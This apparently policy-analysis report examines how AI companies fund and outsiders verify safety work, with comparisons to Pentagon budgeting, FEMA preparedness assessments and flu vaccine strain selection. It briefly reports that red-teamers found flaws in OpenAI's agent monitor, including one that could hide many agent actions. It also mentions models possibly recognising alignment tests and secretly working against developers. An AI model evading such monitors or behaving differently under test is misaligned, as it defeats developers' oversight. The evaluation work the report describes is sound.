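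A company could combine the two approaches. It could set a schedule of minimum safety shares in advance, tied to capability milestones as Gan suggests, and require the board's approval to go below them. At each review, the company would decide how fast development could proceed and which safeguards to fund first. It could also raise the share above the minimum if the review found new dangers, or evidence that safety work was speeding up capability. This rule would prevent an executive from using an uncertain finding to cut the basic research budget, a protection that OpenAI's 20% pledge did not give its safety team.

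### Rivals

Gan assumes that the developer follows the rule it is given and that its rivals don't react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the leading company gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

When this risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, the leader slows down out of self-interest and lets safety catch up. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects of the other. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but both companies can keep racing even when safety improves at nearly the maximum rate of capability progress. A larger safety budget may therefore fail to slow a race. Safety progress in the model doesn't depend on what the companies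 spend, so the model can't be used to work out the best share for safety.

The number of companies may also matter. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the resulting AI is more dangerous. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects success to leave it worse off. A voluntary safety share would be hardest to maintain in such a crowded industry, because any company that kept to it would fall behind those that didn't.

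Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal models until deployment. A company that breaks an understanding with its rival can build a lead before the rival notices, and a longer gap between development and deployment allows a larger lead. A company deciding whether to keep an expensive safety share would therefore want to know what its rivals are building as well as what they have released.

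## How outsiders check that the work was done

After a company funds a safeguard, someone has to check whether it exists, works and was ready in time. A safeguard can exist without running everywhere it should, as the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors showed. Staff can look for such gaps, but they may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the safeguard, and they work for executives who want to launch products. Outsiders are less prone to both problems, but they depend on the company for access.

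### External review of Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy describes a formal review by outsiders, who need long experience of testing for dangerous capabilities and must understand how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their managers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic says it should avoid teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. It consults its board about the choice of reviewer and needs the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

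Reviewers receive the Risk Report with only two kinds of material removed: what the law forbids Anthropic to share and what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. Reviewers can divide the sections as long as every section goes to at least one reviewer. They comment on whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risk further. They also judge whether Anthropic had good reasons for its cuts to the public version.

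Anthropic sends outside reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report and decided what to do, so the review can expose a bad decision but comes too late to prevent it. Anthropic calls the process an experiment and hopes to complete reviews before the board and the Trust see the report.

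A full review is mandatory only if two conditions hold. The first is that the report covers a model that Anthropic has found to cross its threshold for automated research. The second is that the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the second condition holds.

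The first condition became harder to interpret in November 2026, because Anthropic found that its overall progress, rather than a particular model, had met the threshold. On a strict reading, Anthropic might still have no model that makes review mandatory. However, the plans it lists beside the threshold include review by at least one "candid and disinterested" outside expert, regardless of any redactions. Its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, should show which reading the company follows.

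Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a public or private review of a whole Risk Report or particular sections, even when the policy doesn't require one. It could, for instance, send the section on biological safeguards to a specialist. Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly, but the policy gives the Trust no power over the safety budget.

About once a year, Anthropic must also hire a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This auditor could discover that a report came out late or that the board was never told about a decision. When Anthropic reviewed its own record in 2024, it found similar lapses. For example, it had changed its tests of autonomous work without first amending the policy, which was arguably required. The audit covers procedure, not results, so a company could pass even if its classifier barely worked.

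### What the reviewers have found

METR has written most of the published reviews of Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic gave METR its unredacted assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. METR also saw a draft of the internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

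METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It found the alignment tests less convincing, because the model might have recognized them as tests and they had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that would not have been available to anyone deciding whether to release it.

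Outsiders who can see the underlying data can also catch plain mistakes. When METR reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. The sample was also small and the questions too coarse. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model and partly because there were no public reports of the model automating a whole field of research.

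METR reviewed two sections of the August Risk Report. METR's *Updates* dates the review of misalignment to 20 October and the review of automated research to 5 November, 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published the report. The 30-day period starts when a formal reviewer receives the full text, so these reviews weren't necessarily late. But the second appeared only nine days before the earliest date for the next Risk Report, which left little time to act on its criticisms. Neither review covered biological weapons, the area where Anthropic had just disclosed its missing filters.

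The November review drew on METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic, which METR describes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

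Outsiders could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't false. But it concealed how close the company believed it was to a figure that matters for its threshold.

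In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded from the investigation that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later announced the same finding. It had already been preparing its own analysis, so METR may not have changed the outcome, but readers heard the finding from METR first.

Most readers can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for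 going faster. This worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. One reason to embed evaluators is that tests of a finished model may reveal little about how it behaves outside those tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, made this point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An evaluator inside the company can also study how staff trained the model and what it did in real work.

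The best published evidence of what such evaluators can find comes from a trial at OpenAI. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher there from 21 July to 11 August to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR reported in March that one of its employees had also found several new vulnerabilities during a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic.

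OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in actual use. The trial tested whether the safeguards worked, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A short return visit would have been enough to check them, and evaluators who stay for months could check fixes routinely.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Developers had similar control over an earlier METR pilot. Any participating company could withdraw partway through, and METR explicitly mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

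The newer agreements are stronger. In October, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The METR employees can't routinely see customer data, legally privileged conversations or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require cuts in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks the cuts go too far, it can say so publicly.

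OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them, and plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be cut, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

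These teams have had little time to publish anything. McCandlish said METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic was a separate project. Apollo's four months run until about March 2027.

Funding for evaluators is another difficulty. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Such a partnership would also be hard to reconcile with the standard of disinterest in Anthropic's own review policy. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly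 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported. It received about $71 million in commitments in six months, so donors can evidently support at least one large evaluator.

Evaluators also need employees to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, one of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and evaluators who work in a company's offices learn much less if staff avoid them.

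### What the White House accord asks

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

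- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with what they uncover.

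The last layer addresses the weakness in OpenAI's trial by making somebody responsible for what happens after an evaluator finds a fault. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the promises into law later.

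### Grading the frameworks

Outsiders can also grade what companies have promised without any access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, the supporting passages, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

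Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from omitting promises that at least one competitor had already made. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best existing practices |
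|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. An outsider can't easily tell when a company has broken a promise this vague.

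The scores measure companies' documents rather than their safety. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down, that they checked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, and that scoring involved judgement. The scores are also dated. Two months after the study appeared, Anthropic replaced the framework that had earned it 34%. The study is most useful for showing a company which commitments its competitors have already found practical.

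### Duties in law

The wording of a framework matters more when a government can enforce it. California's SB 53 allows the state to fine a large frontier developer for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that makes vague promises therefore runs less risk of a fine than one that makes precise promises.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which turns the AI Act's broad duties into specific steps. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

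| Law | What the developer must review | How often | Who sees the results | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice | Its framework and the risks of its models | The framework at least yearly, and reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
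| California's SB 53 | Its framework and the catastrophic risks from internal use | The framework at least yearly, and internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The public sees the framework, and the state's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Its framework | At least yearly | The public and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

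The European rules go furthest on outside checks. Signatories of the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or an early search found no suitable evaluator. California only requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. The penalties differ even more. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a European fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion, while a single Californian fine would be negligible.

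Developers must also report serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York will allow 72 hours. California counts from when the company discovers the incident, so its deadline would not have helped during the months when nobody had noticed Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents.

### Whether anyone checks the resources

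Few of these checks cover whether a safety team had enough people, money or computing power. The Code of Practice comes closest, as it calls for a company's management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to those responsible for managing severe risks. The AI Office can ask how a company has done this, but the Code sets no minimum amount, and the company is the first to judge what is appropriate.

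METR saw data on staff numbers and training compute during its investigation of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny. It used the data to work out why the company's models were improving faster, not whether safety work had enough staff or compute. Anthropic itself estimates that it gave 6% of its research computing to safety. Reviewers of its Risk Reports could recommend more spending to reduce risk, but nothing obliges the company to show them a budget.

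Secrecy makes a developer's use of resources harder to check than its documents. Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as commercially sensitive, and its policy forbids reviewers to disclose a model's cost or size. A reviewer who learned that a safeguard was late because its engineers had moved to another project might be able to report the delay but not the figures behind it.

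The annual procedural audit could cover some of this without a change in policy, because the policy already requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee resources. An auditor could ask what each safety team requested, what it received and when it finished. At Heron's developer, the auditor would see that the safety team got fifteen fewer engineers than it requested. The auditor would still have to ask whether those engineers would have fixed the classifiers, since some delays come from hard research problems.

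Embedded evaluators could make a similar check on safeguards already in use. Business Today reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. An evaluator with access to the logs could find out how many people read those cases, how long each case waits for review, and whether the wait grows as the company runs more agents.

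## Planning against changing threats in defence, emergency management and vaccines

The US Defense Department, American emergency managers and the makers of influenza vaccines all have to plan protection against threats that may change before the protection is ready. Each works to a regular cycle, and in each the longest wait for a response to a new threat is roughly

longest wait = interval between planning decisions + lead time

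Reviewing more often shortens only the wait for a decision, not the time needed to carry it out. If an organisation decides once a year and then needs two years to build, deciding every six months cuts the longest wait from 36 months to 30. All three systems therefore also have some way to act between scheduled reviews.

### How the Pentagon turns a threat into a budget

The US Department of Defense allocates its money through a process called planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE). Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced the first version in 1961 to tie spending to strategy. The process runs every year, and work on each budget typically begins more than two years before the department expects to spend the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

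| Phase | Who leads | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The under secretary for policy | The national security, defence and military strategies | Guidance on which forces and abilities to develop |
| Programming | The director of cost assessment and program evaluation | The guidance, and a five-year proposal from each military department and agency | An updated five-year plan for forces, people and money |
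| Budgeting | The comptroller | Detailed estimates for the first year of the five-year proposals | The department's part of the president's budget request |
| Execution | The secretary's office, with the military departments and agencies | Money from Congress | Spending, and a review of what it achieved |

In the programming phase, each military department has to describe the risks of not funding or underfunding a programme. The secretary can then see the risks of a cut before approving it. Anthropic's Risk Reports, by contrast, don't have to cover a safeguard's cost or staffing.

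Money to counter a new threat can take more than a year and a half to arrive through the regular defence budget. Suppose that in March 2027 intelligence analysts discover a drone that existing defences can't stop. The president sent Congress the budget request for fiscal year 2028 the month before. Congress could add money for a countermeasure itself, but otherwise the department has to include it in the request for fiscal 2029. The department sends that request to the White House budget office in December 2027, and the president sends it to Congress in February 2028. Fiscal 2029 begins on 1 October 2028, 19 months after the discovery.

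Even then, the money may not arrive if Congress hasn't agreed a budget in time. Congress usually responds by passing a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps existing programmes running but generally forbids new ones. According to the Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), the uncertainty typically hampers spending for about a quarter of the fiscal year, or longer. Work on the countermeasure might therefore not start until January 2029, after 22 months.

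Funding could have come much faster if the analysts had found the drone earlier, in November 2026. Senior officials might then have forced a late change into the fiscal 2028 request, and money could have been available 11 months after the discovery. The department makes such changes up to the last minute, but they usually need support from senior officials.

Further delays also follow once funding is approved. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, expected the average delivery time for major weapons programmes to increase from 12 years. A quicker budget alone would do little for a 12-year programme, though a countermeasure that adapts existing equipment could be ready far sooner.

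### What the reform commission found

Congress set up the commission to find out whether PPBE still worked. Over two years, its 14 members and their staff conducted more than 400 interviews. They found much worth keeping in the process, which is repeatable, brings analysis into budget decisions and lets many parts of the department give their views. It also makes officials consider costs several years ahead, which counteracts the temptation to fund whatever seems urgent at the time.

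The most consistent complaint was that the defence department couldn't respond quickly to new threats or new technology. Part of the problem was that the military departments typically drew up their programmes before the secretary's office had finished the guidance meant to direct them. The guidance was often a consensus document, and sometimes it lacked clear instructions. A military department could therefore follow every phase of the process and still produce a budget that barely reflected the latest strategy.

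The rules on spending cause other problems. Most operating money expires at the end of the fiscal year, so officials rush to spend what remains, sometimes on things they don't much need. Congress also provides money in separate categories for research, procurement and operations. These categories worked when engineers designed a weapon, factories built it and the army then maintained it, but they suit software badly because programmers keep developing it while people use it.

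The commission recommended replacing PPBE with a Defense Resourcing System made up of strategy, resource allocation and execution. Analysts would study threats and costs continuously, senior leaders would settle the guidance by February of the year before the budget request, and the military departments would make one submission instead of two. The commission also wanted to let the department carry 5% of its operating money into a second year.

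The department has kept PPBE but changed parts of it. In July 2025 it asked Congress for the 5% carry-over (Department of Defense, *FY 2026 President’s Budget Activities and Proposals*, 2025). In November 2025 it made a larger internal change, described in the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). It began closing down the system through which the Joint Staff approved the military's requirements for new equipment. A senior council will now rank the most important operational problems each year, and a new board will take the highest-ranked ones and recommend what to fund, change or cancel.

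The board can also draw on a new Joint Acceleration Reserve, which started with the fiscal 2027 budget cycle. At the beginning of each cycle, officials hold back part of the department's planned total without deciding which projects will get it. A promising solution that emerges during the cycle no longer has to take money from a programme that already has supporters. However, the board allocates the reserve as part of the normal annual budget request, and the rest of PPBE keeps its usual timetable. The reserve gives a late idea a better chance of entering the next budget, but it doesn't provide money as soon as a threat appears.

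Congress has been cautious about going further. In January 2026, the lawmakers who write the spending bills backed faster weapons buying but wanted the Pentagon to improve its procedures before getting more freedom over spending (Federal News Network, *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD’s acquisition reform agenda*, 2026). By July, members of both houses worried that the Pentagon wasn't using the flexibility it already had, according to Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

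### Urgent needs and transfers within the year

The department has two main ways to act without waiting for the next budget. The first is reprogramming, which means moving money that Congress provided for something else. In 2025 the department could generally make transfers of up to $15 million on its own authority. For research and procurement, the limit was 20% of the budget line if that was lower, so small programmes had less freedom. The department asked to raise the limits to $25 million for research, $30 million for operations and $40 million for procurement, and to end the 20% rule.

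Larger transfers need approval from Congress, which can be slow. In January 2026, lawmakers argued that the department caused much of the delay by sending requests without enough detail, which left their committees waiting. They thought approvals would be faster under the same rules if officials sent the full justification at the start.

The second way is for the commander of US forces in a region to submit a request. The commander can submit a joint urgent operational need for something that troops lack in a current operation, or a joint emergent operational need if the operation is still ahead. The Joint Staff and a rapid acquisition office then look for a solution outside the ordinary requirements process. When the department closed that ordinary process, it told the Joint Staff to keep receiving and prioritizing commanders' needs and to simplify the urgent procedure. A commander's request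 still needs money, so the two routes often have to be used together.

An AI company could easily adopt the urgent request. Staff who investigate misuse may notice a new attack weeks before the next capability review, and a formal route to the chief executive would let them make a request without first persuading several managers. Congress's complaint about missing details applies here too, because a safety team would get a quicker answer if it had already worked out how many engineers and processors each likely emergency would require.

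A reserve would also work well for AI developers, and reserving computing power would cost them less than keeping a reserve costs the Pentagon. A developer could set aside some of its processors for new safety needs and run interruptible experiments on them in the meantime. Heron's safety team could have begun using them on the day of the finding. A reserve of people is harder to arrange, because moving engineers off a half-finished project is more disruptive than interrupting an experiment on a processor.

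Starting a budget two years ahead would make no sense for a company whose chief executive can reassign processors within days. But some of the rules that slow defence budgeting also protect programmes. Once Congress has provided money for a purpose, officials can't simply spend it on something else. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no such protection when executives turned down its requests for computing power. A developer that copied only the Pentagon's methods for moving money quickly would also make it easier to take money from safety work.

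### How emergency managers set targets and measure gaps

American states and cities plan for disasters using two assessments designed by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and explained in its *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) and Stakeholder Preparedness Review* (2018). In the THIRA, normally repeated every three years, a jurisdiction describes the disasters that worry it most, estimates their effects and sets a target for each capability it would need. Every year, it compares its current capabilities with those targets in the Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR).

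Suppose a coastal county fears a large earthquake. It estimates that 20,000 people would lose their homes, and sets itself the target of sheltering all of them within 24 hours and for two weeks afterwards. In this year's SPR, the county finds that it has:

- buildings for 18,000 people
- trained staff to look after 14,000
- beds for 12,000.

It can properly shelter only 12,000 people, so its gap is 8,000. Last year it had beds for 13,000. It has since lost 2,000 beds when a warehouse flooded and bought 1,000 with a federal grant.

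The county reports these changes as well as the total. According to FEMA's *National Risk and Capability Assessment*, jurisdictions record which capabilities they lost, sustained and built over the year, and what FEMA's grants contributed. They also sort their gaps into planning, organisation, equipment, training and exercises, and describe how they intend to close them.

Sorting the gap can change what the county buys, because it shows separate shortages of beds, staff and buildings that a single score for "shelter" would hide. If the county spent its whole grant on 6,000 more beds, it would have beds for 18,000 people but staff for only 14,000, so it could shelter just 2,000 more people. To shelter 18,000, it would also have to train enough staff for another 4,000, and to reach the full target it would also need more buildings.

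Other federal grants are allocated with less information. GAO found that the US health department had set out 15 public health and four health care capabilities for its preparedness programmes, but didn't collect or analyse data on whether jurisdictions could meet them. The department therefore had a poor basis for deciding where its money was needed.

### Gaps that grants did not close

State and local governments have to assess their response capabilities every year to receive certain FEMA grants, according to GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*. The results are supposed to influence how they spend the money. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA)* lists grant investment strategies among the uses of the assessments, along with emergency plans, training and mutual aid agreements with neighbours. But a jurisdiction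 can still spend its grant on something other than the largest gap it reports.

GAO audited the results in *National Preparedness*. From 2013 to 2018, jurisdictions directed $7.3 billion of $8.3 billion in preparedness grants, or 88%, to preventing attacks, responding to disasters and capabilities that serve every purpose, such as planning. They already considered themselves best prepared in these areas. Since 2013, they had consistently given their lowest ratings to some capabilities in recovery, mitigation and protection, including disaster housing and cybersecurity, according to HSToday's summary of the audit. FEMA had encouraged jurisdictions to work on these gaps but didn't limit how they used the grants for particular capabilities.

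Six years of assessments had identified the same weak areas, but the jurisdictions had moved little money towards them. The figures don't prove that they spent badly. The jurisdictions may have been better at responding to disasters because they had spent so much on it, and they would lose some of that ability if they stopped. A fire service, for example, needs new equipment even when its rating is high.

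GAO recommended that FEMA work out how to close the gaps across all levels of government, then tell Congress and the White House budget office how much it would cost. FEMA agreed, and in 2022 it developed a national version of the SPR, the first such self-assessment of federal capabilities. GAO now lists the recommendation as implemented because FEMA did the analysis, which doesn't mean that the country has closed the gaps. GAO later examined disaster response in selected states and found that their capability levels still varied widely.

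FEMA's guide to the assessments is still the 2018 edition, but the agency lost staff in 2025 while its responsibilities in a disaster stayed the same. GAO warned that spreading fewer people over as many disasters or more could weaken the federal response, as HSToday reported. GAO also found that FEMA hadn't based the cuts on an analysis of its workforce or a forecast of future needs, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Government Watchdog Dings FEMA for Staff Reductions and Lack of Planning*. FEMA therefore made the cuts without the kind of comparison between abilities and needs that it expects each year from every state that wants certain grants.

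Gaps identified in an SPR have no standard lead time. A county can buy beds within months, but training a specialist rescue team or arranging housing for thousands of families may take years. If a disaster strikes before a gap is closed, neighbouring jurisdictions send crews and federal agencies supply what the state lacks. For instance, the Army Corps of Engineers cleared debris after the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires.

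### What an AI company could take from THIRA and SPR

AI developers would gain most from writing targets the way emergency managers do. An outsider could check whether a target like "shelter 20,000 people within 24 hours" had been met, but not one like "strong monitoring". A developer might aim to review every high-priority alert within an hour, even at ten times the usual volume. OpenAI already requires its teams to set a level of effectiveness for each safeguard. Adding the expected volume and a time limit would show how much staff and computing power the safeguard needs.

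The county's calculation also has a close equivalent at AI companies. If a company doubles the number of conversations its classifiers can check without adding people to read the alerts, much of the extra computing power will produce a queue of unread alerts. Before asking for money, the safety team would need to know which resource was limiting its work.

The annual record of what was lost is the part most likely to reveal problems that developers miss. Companies tend to report the safeguards they have built, but they are less likely to check whether old ones still work everywhere, as the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors showed. Requiring teams to report losses would give them a reason to check.

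Borrowing resources in an emergency would transfer much less well to AI companies. A county that runs short of beds can get them from the next county because the same earthquake rarely hits both equally hard. A flaw in a widely used type of classifier could affect several AI companies at once, and each would need its own engineers. A company also could not recover stolen model weights by calling for help afterwards, since the thieves could keep copies.

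The three-year interval would be too long for AI developers as well. The county can plan with a three-year-old estimate because the number of people an earthquake might leave homeless changes slowly. People who attack AI systems also look for the weakest point, whereas an earthquake is no more likely to hit a district because it lacks a shelter.

### Choosing influenza strains before the season

Influenza viruses change constantly, so a vaccine that worked last winter may protect poorly next winter. The World Health Organization (WHO) brings experts together twice a year to recommend which viruses the next vaccines should contain. They meet in February for the northern hemisphere and in September for the southern, according to WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026).

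For the winter of 2026–27, the experts spent four days examining data from around the world, and WHO announced its choice of three strains on 27 February 2026. Regulators and manufacturers use the recommendations to develop, produce and license the vaccines, according to WHO's *Recommendations for influenza vaccine composition for the 2026-2027 northern hemisphere season* (2026). The European Medicines Agency's *EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition for the season 2026/2027* (2026) followed on 26 March.

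Flu vaccine production takes about six months. Many manufacturers grow the virus in hens' eggs, then purify, test and package it. Others grow it in cells or make the necessary protein or genetic material directly. WHO lists strains separately for egg-based and other vaccines, and in February 2026 the two lists differed for two of the three strains.

The experts therefore have to choose in February for an epidemic that may peak around the end of the year or later. If they waited until July, they would know much more about the virus, but the vaccine wouldn't be ready until after winter had begun.

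### When the virus changed after the choice

The forecast used to choose the flu vaccine for the northern winter of 2014–15 was wrong. One component of the vaccine targeted an A(H3N2) virus first found in Texas in 2012. By the time the season arrived, H3N2 viruses had drifted, meaning that they had accumulated mutations that made antibodies to the vaccine strain less effective. Most of the H3N2 viruses circulating in the United States differed from the vaccine strain (Appiah, Blanton and colleagues, 2015, *Influenza Activity*). In Gainesville, Florida, the main virus belonged to a different genetic group from the one in the vaccine (Lednicky, Iovine and colleagues, 2016, *Hemagglutinin Gene Clade 3C.2a Influenza A(H3N2) Viruses, Alachua County, Florida, USA, 2014–15*).

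Researchers measured the damage while the season was still under way. *Early Estimates of Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* covered 2,321 American patients who had sought care for a respiratory illness by 2 January 2015. Everyone took a test for influenza, and the researchers compared the vaccination rates of those who tested positive and negative:

effectiveness = 100% × (1 − odds ratio)

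The odds ratio is the odds that a patient with influenza had been vaccinated, divided by the same odds for a patient without it. Among patients with influenza, 49% had been vaccinated, which gives odds of 0.49/0.51, or 0.96. Among those without it, 56% had been vaccinated, which gives odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. The ratio is 0.75, so the vaccine appeared to prevent about 25% of cases. After adjusting for age, health and other differences between the groups, the researchers estimated 23%. Vaccination in the southern hemisphere's 2025 season reduced doctor visits for influenza by about half.

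Studies elsewhere found even less protection against H3N2. A Canadian network of doctors estimated effectiveness at −8% (95% confidence interval −50% to 23%), as reported in *Mid-Season Estimates of Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness against Influenza A(H3N2) Hospitalization*. *Effectiveness of influenza vaccine in preventing medically-attended influenza virus infection* gives an estimate of −15.8% for Israel (interval −72.8% to 22.4%). A negative figure means that vaccinated people were more common among the influenza cases than among the other patients. But both intervals include zero, so the results are consistent with a vaccine that did nothing or helped slightly, and aren't good evidence of harm.

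D'Mello, Brammer and colleagues (2015) reported in *Influenza Activity* that by late February 2015, Americans aged 65 and over had the highest rate of hospital admission for influenza since this kind of tracking began in 2005. The mismatch probably contributed, but it can't explain the whole increase, because H3N2 seasons tend to be worse for older people anyway.

The same delay happened again in 2025. A new H3N2 variant, subclade K, emerged around August, roughly six months after WHO had chosen the strains for the coming northern winter. It spread rapidly, and the season started early, according to ReachMD. WHO kept its timetable and included the variant in its recommendations for the following winter, so northern countries would get a vaccine designed for it in the autumn of 2026, more than a year after it emerged.

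### Getting ahead of the vaccine calendar

When a very different virus appears, health authorities can act without waiting for their next scheduled meeting. In 2009, scientists identified a new pandemic strain in April, and manufacturers made a separate vaccine against it. Manufacturing still took months. Americans first received the vaccine in October, and by then the virus had spread around the world.

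WHO also tries to shorten that delay by preparing for viruses that may never cause a pandemic. Its experts track influenza that people catch from animals, and in February 2026 they recommended developing a new candidate vaccine virus, the starting material for a vaccine, against one of these strains. Twenty-five human infections with animal influenza viruses had occurred since the previous September, with no reported spread between people. If one of these viruses began to spread, manufacturers would already have completed an early step in making a vaccine.

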